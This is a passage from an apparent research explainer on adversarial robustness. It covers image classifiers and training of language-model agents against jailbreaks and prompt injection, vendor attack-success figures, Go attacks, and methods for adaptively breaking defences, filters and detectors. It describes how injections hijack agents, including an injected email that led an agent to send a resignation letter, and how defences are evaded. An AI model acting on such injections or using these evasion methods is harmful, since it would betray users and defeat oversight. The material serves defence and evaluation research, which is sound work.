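| ImageNet, max norm, ε = 4/255 | 78.6% / 59.7% | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 (8.5) |

Neither gap isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary models often have newer designs, so the gap to them also includes the effect of those designs. On CIFAR, the matched gap probably understates the effect of adversarial training. Many of its reference figures come from the papers that introduced the architectures, one of them from 2016, while the leading robust models trained on tens or hundreds of millions of extra synthetic images. An ordinary model with the same advantages would probably do better than those references. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one, though every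 ImageNet match is exact.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model is right 99.5% of the time and the most robust model 93.68%, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many errors. For a service that attackers seldom target, those extra errors could easily outweigh the benefit of robustness.

Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must lower its accuracy on clean images. Some theoretical work treats the trade-off as inherent, while other researchers attribute it to overly strong training attacks or a poor definition of robustness. Bunzel found only two robust models that were more accurate than their matched ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Combining models can reduce the loss. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with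 the leading model, it is 4 points less accurate under attack and 1.5 points more accurate on clean images, but it has to run two networks.

### Scaling laws and the 90% ceiling

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points between Mądry and colleagues' model and the 2024 record, as developers moved to larger networks and to synthetic training images from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more of the same would go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula of the kind that developers use to plan large language models:

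loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by a score that is zero when their statistics match those of real images.

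The formula predicted the loss well for two image generators that the team had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With about the same compute, the team trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and the smaller network scored about one point higher. A larger run then produced the current record of 73.71%.

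The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for the record model. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

To find out why there would be a ceiling, the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled these images. The researchers labelled about 64% correctly on average, well below their score on the clean versions. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every attacked image that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

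The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the altered image now looked like something else. No model can be expected to score 100% on a test that still counts the original label as correct for such images. The team also has early evidence that the attacks used in training produce invalid images, in which case adversarial training teaches the model some wrong labels.

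The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because one comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond any network the team trained and the other from three people who worked on the project. The images are also tiny, so a small change can make a cat look like a dog more easily than it could in a large photograph. Still, the count of invalid images helps explain the leaderboard scores. About 7 of the 26 points between the best model and a perfect score come from images that may have no right answer, and the other 19 or so are errors on images that people can still recognise.

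Nobody has since tested the ceiling directly or beaten the leaderboard record. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied scale using a different kind of attack. They tested 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, on images with visible alterations such as overlaid geometric patterns and changes of artistic style. Ten times as much training data lowered the average attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. The larger models tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that data quality matters, and it gives little hope that scale alone will solve the problem.

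### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training gives a model measured resistance to the kind of change it was trained against. Its resistance to other changes is much less certain, even when a person would see them as similar.

Max-norm and ℓ2 budgets each allow attacks that the other rules out. A max-norm budget of 8/255 limits the change in each colour value to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker put the whole change into a single colour value and move it by 0.5, sixteen times as far. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, which the max-norm budget allows, gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

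Wang and colleagues report that robustness drops sharply when training and testing use different norms, and that improving it in the max norm typically reduces it in ℓ2. Developers can train against several norms at once, but the model then has to balance more conflicting goals. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, puts the average worst-case gap between norms at 23.5 points across ten models. That figure is only a rough guide, because the paper's list of the top ten models on RobustBench omits the actual leaders.

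Training with a larger ε also has limits. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, trained at ε = 0.3, resisted attacks up to that size but failed abruptly against slightly larger ones. No defence is possible once an attacker can change every pixel by more than half of its range, because they can then turn any image into a plain grey square.

A sticker, or adversarial patch, falls outside the budget because it can completely change the few pixels it covers. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees also exceeds the budget, because it shifts every edge and changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier findings that simple rotations and shifts fool leading classifiers, and that changing only hue and saturation can push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. Those findings are not specific to adversarially trained models, but training with a max-norm objective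 would not prepare a model for such changes.

Developers can also train a classifier on a new kind of image change, but the benefit again depends on how similar the attack is to the changes used in training. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained an ImageNet classifier on a set of images, half of which had a faint geometric pattern over them. The classifier became more robust to patterns with other shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. People were far more accurate, with six volunteers averaging more than 93% in a test with ten easy classes, even when the pattern was strong.

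Adversarial training can make a model worse at handling ordinary disturbances. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, and they add that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the same collection, which also includes noise and blur.

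Longer training does not fix these problems and can cause robust overfitting, in which a model, after a certain point, keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images while its robust accuracy on new images falls. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) notes that stopping training early is a common remedy. More data should also help. In most of their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough synthetic images to show the network each one only once, which gives it less opportunity to memorise them.

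### Poisoned training data

Adversarial training offers little protection against poisoning, because its objective takes every training image and label as given. If an attacker has added images that carry a trigger and a wrong label, the training loop searches for the worst small change to each of these images and trains the model to give the wrong label despite that change. This could make the backdoor more reliable, since the model learns to respond to slightly altered versions of the trigger.

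The budget is also too small to remove a visible trigger. An attack limited to 8 steps out of 255 could not darken the bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used enough to remove it, so the model could still learn the poisoner's intended rule. This conclusion is based on how the method works, and experiments might reveal exceptions for very faint triggers. AutoAttack tests small changes to clean test images, so a model with a backdoor could still rank high on RobustBench.

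## Adversarial training of language models and agents

Developers also use adversarial training to protect chatbots and agents against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Because text has no natural equivalent of the small perturbation budget ε, developers can't say in advance which attacks the training covers.

### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can change an image in small steps, such as moving a pixel from 100 to 101, but it cannot do this with text because there is nothing between one token and another. The attacker has to search through possible strings instead, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens. Gradients can suggest which swaps might help, but the attacker must run the model on each candidate to find out. That makes a strong attack much too slow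 to repeat at every training step.

Counting changed words would not give a useful limit either, because two prompts can ask for the same thing without sharing any words, and an attacker can put any amount of text on a malicious web page.

Whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded is also partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide if the answer was really harmful, whereas an image label is simply right or wrong. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used five AI judges from different companies on 6,840 answers that an automated scorer had flagged. Individual judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of them harmful. Franco counted a jailbreak when four of the five agreed, which gave an attack success rate of 5.76% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Requiring only one vote would have given 10.39%, and requiring all five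 would have given 1.37%. Some answers opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

### Training on collected attacks

The simplest method works on prompts that have already succeeded:

1. Collect successful attacks from hired testers, public contests or another AI model.
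2. Write the right response to each, which is a refusal for a jailbreak and the user's original task for a prompt injection.
3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary requests and with harmless ones that look suspicious.
4. Attack the new model and repeat.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block story passages in which someone gets hurt, paid contractors to find injuries it missed, and trained it again on what they found. After this adversarial training, the average time a contractor needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested edits, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Time is a reasonable substitute for ε here because it measures the effort an attack takes. Doubling that time will deter some attackers, but the contractors still found failures.

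Developers can automate the first step. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial strings and improved them slightly during training, which takes less computation than starting a new search for each example. Their model became very resistant to the gradient-guided attack that produced the strings, but much less so to attacks in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. Adversarial training on text can therefore also fail to protect against changes it did not cover.

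The harmless requests in step 3 are meant to prevent over-refusal, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy. A model that refused every request would resist every attack but be useless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has an example from undisguised coding requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.4% compared with 89.0%) but completed fewer of the legitimate security tasks (91.6% compared with 99.8%).

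### Training on internal activations

Between reading a prompt and choosing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list per token at each layer. These are continuous, so PGD works on them. Latent adversarial training, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues described in 2024, attacks the activations instead of the text:

min_Θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_Θ(f_Θ(x) + δ), y) ]

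Here f_Θ denotes the layers before the attack, g_Θ the layers after it, and y the desired response. The objective is the same as Mądry and colleagues' except for where δ enters.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) made the attack more specific. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The developer first holds the parameters fixed and uses PGD to find a change to the activations that makes the harmful answer likely. The developer then keeps that change in place and adjusts the parameters to make the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely. Training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. The resulting model resisted jailbreaks better than one trained with Mazeika and colleagues' method, and its training took orders of magnitude less computation. The team also used the technique to weaken backdoors.

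Training against a model's internal states could protect it from jailbreak prompts the developer has not seen, if many different jailbreaks push the model into similar states. The method again sets a limit ε, but on changes to activations, and nobody knows how to translate it into a limit on text. The limit may allow changes that no possible prompt could produce and exclude changes that some prompts cause.

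Circuit breakers also work on activations, but their training uses no attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) run harmful answers and ordinary conversations through both the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original. If h is the original's activation and h′ the new model's, the loss on harmful text is max(0, cos(h, h′)), which is zero when the two are orthogonal. On ordinary text the loss is the distance ‖h − h′‖, which keeps the new model's activations close to the original's. After training, a model that starts to write a harmful answer should produce nonsense, whatever the prompt.

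In the team's tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%. Most of those attacks were existing methods, and later attacks designed specifically to defeat circuit breakers succeeded far more often.

### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

Refusal training does little against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. "Forward this message to the accountant" is fine when it comes from the user but dangerous when it comes from a stranger's email, so the model has to learn to tell who gave the instruction.

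In StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), a program puts the user's instruction and outside data in separate parts of the model's input, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in this format. Some examples include an extra instruction in the data part, and the correct response ignores it and answers the user. The design resembles the standard defence against SQL injection, which sends a database its commands and data separately. However, the model has only learned a strong tendency to respect the separation, which a database enforces.

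SecAlign (2024), from an overlapping team, uses the same format with a different training signal. For each poisoned input x there is a good response y⁺, which follows the user, and a bad one y⁻, which follows the injection. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the same probability before training, σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. StruQ only raises the probability of the good response.

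In the developers' own tests, that difference mattered against attacks optimised with gradients. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these attacks succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign. Both methods cut the success rate of handwritten injections to around zero. Adaptive attackers have since beaten both defences.

OpenAI uses a related method, the instruction hierarchy, to train its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists this training as one of several layers of defence. Another is a set of AI monitors, which the company can update against a new attack faster than it can retrain a model.

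### The Atlas loop

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. In December 2025 the company released an update to the agent after its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker and the agent train against each other:

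1. The attacker, itself a language model, writes a candidate injection aimed at a harmful action such as a bank transfer.
2. A simulator runs the agent on the injected content and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and goes through several such rounds before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the attacker more likely to write injections like those that succeeded.
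5. OpenAI trains the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently work, and releases the new version.

This is the same min-max problem, but with a trained attacker instead of PGD and no perturbation bound ε. The attacker can search for harm that takes dozens of steps to carry out. In the published example, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

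OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outsiders because its attacker has more computing power and sees the agent's reasoning, which the company does not show to users. The recorded attacks also help improve monitors and other safeguards. But the agent learns only from attacks that this attacker finds, and outsiders may try different ones. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update. It described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions.

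### Developers' measurements in 2026

Anthropic has published more figures on prompt injection than its competitors. In February 2026 it tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate reached 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

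By July, Anthropic had tested Opus 5 in four settings. The table gives the results with extended thinking. Each cell after the first row shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attacker | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | Static: 1,130 known attacks | 5.5% | 2.0% | Not tested |
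| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Optimised against earlier models | 7.03%; 23 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.18%; 4 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Optimised on the test cases | 7.14%; 7 | 0.54%; 1 | 0.25%; 1 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Professional testers | 31.5%; 81 | 3.70%; 11 | 0%; 0 |

The computer-use row probably continues the February series. The earlier figures of 78.6% and 57.1% are exactly 11 and 8 out of 14. If the scenarios stayed the same, Opus 4.6 failed in 11 of them, Opus 4.8 in 7 and Opus 5 in 1. The coding figures don't form a series. Opus 4.6 had no failures in February, yet the later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 scenarios, which suggests that the test became harder.

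The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that people had found in contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues ran, choosing those that worked on many models. Opus 5 had the best result, 2.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false confidence, and its figures for another of its models, Mythos 5, support this warning. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called the model's 2.6% on Gray Swan's benchmark the best result yet. In the browser test, however, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of their attempts against the model.

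The attackers in the other three tests adapted to varying degrees. In the coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with a program that had learned to attack earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to the model. Its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, the program would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios within 200 attempts each, but it succeeded in only 13. An attacker who happens on a weak scenario therefore has a much better chance than the 0.56% average.

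The "alone" columns exclude safeguards, so the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 comes from the model. Anthropic does not say how much of it came from adversarial training. General ability seems an unlikely cause. The less powerful Sonnet 5 did best in the browser test without safeguards, with attacks succeeding in 0.93% of attempts, while the more powerful Mythos 5 was almost as easy to attack as Opus 4.8. Each model's training data probably explains more.

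The zero in the browser test holds only with auto mode on, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also points out. Auto mode combines a probe, which flags suspicious content before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It cut the number of failed scenarios from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5, so it would have produced nearly the same result without any improvement in the model.

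Even with zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A good score also does not carry over to every product and attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that a commissioned test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool found a 0.00% attack success rate, but one researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

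OpenAI's figures are sparser but consistently show more failures on injections hidden in outside content than on those typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures on direct attacks and more on attacks that arrived through tools. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. The indirect failure rate of 2.87% is almost 300 times the direct rate. It is hard to compare that figure with Anthropic's, or to tell how much of the robustness comes from training and how much from safeguards, without knowing how far the attacks adapted to the model.

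### An outside test of jailbreaks

Developers choose their own tests, so outside measurements are valuable. In June 2026, Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, published a study of jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1 and a new panel of judges. The study does not cover prompt injection. An uncensored open model attacked each target through its public interface, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

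| Attack | Use of the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over many rewritten prompts | Adapts to each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | None | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | None | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Developers have known these tricks for years, and training on collected attacks should work best against them. Attacks that placed a reworded request in a plausible setting worked far more often, and the adaptive ones usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

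Most of Fable 5's large apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 against the tree search comes from its more frequent empty replies. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of the prompts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Among answered prompts, the tree search succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply could come from a separate filter as easily as from the model's training, so that part of the gap can't be attributed to training. Persuasion still showed a clear difference among answered prompts, succeeding 0.69% of the time against Fable 5 and 3.07% against Opus 4.8.

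Fable 5.1 lost that advantage. Persuasion worked on it about 18 times as often as on its predecessor, while the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the change is uncertain. A stronger attacker would not explain the improvement on child safety, though, and the developers seem to have strengthened that area while another got weaker.

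All these percentages may understate how often a patient attacker could succeed. VentureBeat cites a test by the security firm Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could spread the request over several turns.

### Retrained Go programs

Researchers can test adversarial training without most of these complications in the board game Go. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the best programs play it far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker was generally a poor player. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect.

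Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add positions from the ring attack to the program's training. A new attacker trained against the updated program won 91% of games. The second was to train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, much as OpenAI does with Atlas. The final defender withstood the attackers it had trained against, but a newly trained one beat it in 81% of games. The third was to build a program on a different kind of neural network, which a new attacker beat in 78% of games.

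Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to counter the versions in their training but not the general idea, which is simple enough that a human amateur has used it against KataGo. Go should be an easy case to defend, since the attacker can only place stones on a board, whereas someone attacking a language-model agent through a web page can write anything.

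The Go results most closely parallel Anthropic's coding test, where the attacker had trained on earlier models. Old attackers also did badly against retrained Go programs, and researchers found the weakness only when they trained new attackers against the finished defender. The comparison is limited because Tseng and colleagues' attackers could play a huge number of games against a copy of their target, while someone attacking a commercial agent pays for every attempt and risks losing the account. Language models also learn from far more varied material than board positions, which might help them generalise.

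### Two readings of the record

Optimists can argue that prompt injection will become like email fraud, which filters, training and caution keep at a tolerable level but do not eliminate. The success rate of coding, computer-use and browser attacks fell by about 90% between one Opus model and the next. Anthropic also gave the attackers in its tests advantages that real ones rarely have, including up to 200 attempts and direct knowledge of the scenarios. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale.

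Sceptics would answer that every low figure was measured only against attacks someone has tried. Mythos 5 did well against known injections but badly in the browser, Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than Fable 5, and the Go programs lost to each new attacker. Low rates also matter less when an attack is easy to spread, because one malicious page can reach every agent that visits it. If Opus 5's single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2% on Gray Swan's benchmark carried over to the open web, a page read by a million agents would hijack about 2,000 of them.

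The evidence supports relying on adversarial training against attackers who reuse known methods or get only a few tries, probably most attackers today, but not against a skilled attacker who can practise on the finished system. Adversarial training is therefore worth having for any agent, but it is not enough on its own for one that can move money or delete records.

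## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

In an adaptive evaluation, researchers design attacks against the specific defence they are testing. Because a single successful attack would refute a claim of robustness, no number of failed attacks can prove it. Confidence in a good result should therefore depend on how hard the researchers tried to break the defence.

### How an adaptive evaluation works

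Testers start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For an image classifier, it might describe an attacker who wants any wrong label, knows all the parameters and can change each colour value by up to 8/255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model no experiment could contradict the developer's claims. Testers must also stay within the threat model, because an attack that exceeds this limit does not disprove the developer's claim. They normally assume that the attacker knows the whole design. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if they can replace it easily and attackers cannot discover it by querying the model.

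Next, the testers read the paper and the code to work out what the defence relies on and why existing attacks fail. A complicated defence often depends on only one or two of its parts, and an attack on those parts alone is simpler and stronger than an attack on the whole defence.

They then write an attack objective that includes the defence. Suppose a separate detector network rejects suspicious images before they reach the classifier. An attack that only raises the classifier's loss may produce images that the detector catches, so the attacker needs a single objective that covers both networks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, built one by treating the two networks as a single classifier with an extra class for "attack". If Z_F(x)_j is the classifier's score for class j, and the detector's score Z_D(x) is positive for suspicious images, the extra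 class gets the score

(Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

As long as the highest class score is positive, the extra class wins when the detector flags the input, and an ordinary class wins otherwise. An attack that makes a wrong ordinary class win therefore defeats both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this form partly because its values stay on a similar scale to the classifier's scores, which makes the gradient easier to follow.

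A better value of the attack's objective should also always mean a stronger attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many developers had used objectives for which even a perfect search could end in a failed attack.

The testers then search with a large budget, using many steps, several random starts and more than one kind of attack. If the search fails, they still have to check that the defence isn't merely hiding the gradients. Some defences make the loss so jagged or random that its gradient leads nowhere useful, although adversarial examples still exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs:

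- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on ε succeed less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working. With no limit on ε, for instance, an attacker could replace the whole image. But a defence that shows none of the signs may still obscure its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to mistake the list for a conclusive test, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

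### Detectors and obfuscated gradients

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defence, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One method trained the classifier itself to put adversarial examples into an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time. The defence increased the average change they needed to make to an image by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 in the ℓ2 norm. The separate detector in the example above did no better. These networks had learned to recognise the adversarial examples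 that ordinary attacks produce, and an attacker could easily make ones that looked different.

Athalye and colleagues turned in 2018 to nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which took three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** come from a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image. The attacker runs the real filter but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the filter returns nearly the same image, the attacker can treat it as doing nothing.
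- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the image or network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long loops of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

With these techniques, the team broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training was one of the two methods that did not hide gradients. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with what its developers had claimed, which is largely why researchers still trust the method.

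### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test of some kind. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, in most cases to that of an undefended model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

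The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows how such a test can go wrong. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output jumps and the gradient is valid only very close to the starting point. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made against a separately trained copy.

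Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss close to an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged the gradient over a wide area, using 20,000 random changes to the image at each step. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy, so the addition had made the network less robust. This was probably because the attack used during training also couldn't follow the gradient, and so produced weak examples.

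### Twelve defences for language models

Testing became less rigorous when researchers moved on to language models, partly because the problem is harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a defence that blocks whatever an AI judge labels harmful will get a perfect score by definition if the test uses the same judge. Automated attacks are also weaker on text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, observe that even attacks with no limit on the input often fail without a lot of human work. Testers therefore can't use the check that worked for images, which was to confirm that an unlimited attack always succeeds. Many developers went back to testing with fixed lists of known prompts.

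In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested twelve such defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe every attack as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. They ran the loop in four ways:

- **Gradient search** uses the model's gradients to suggest changes to the text. The team considers it unreliable and used it on only one defence.
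- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model on its own results. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each target.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 queries for each target.
- **Human testers** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. The benchmarks differ, so the rates do not rank the defences against one another.

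| Class of defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | 95% to 99% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on attacks or harmful answers | Circuit breakers 100%; StruQ 100%; Meta SecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | Three filters 90% to 94%; PIGuard 71% |
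| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter successor to SecAlign. Its developers reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks on the same benchmark and succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% against the Llama model from which Meta made Meta SecAlign. The training did slow the search, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

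On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and an automated evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attacked each target and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding on 75%, and the other two did worse. Still, a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses that the larger group found.

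### What repeated attempts add up to

Most of the contestants' submissions failed. Against MELON, 0% to 2.4% worked, depending on the model. But people eventually beat every challenge in the contest.

If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. To keep it below 5% over 200 attempts, a developer would need to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

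Attempts are independent against some randomised defences. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images because it drew new random numbers for each answer. An attacker could send the same image repeatedly, and at a 5% error rate, 59 submissions would give a 95% chance of at least one wrong answer. Against other defences, the formula can overstate the danger, as it did for CAISI's repeated attacks.

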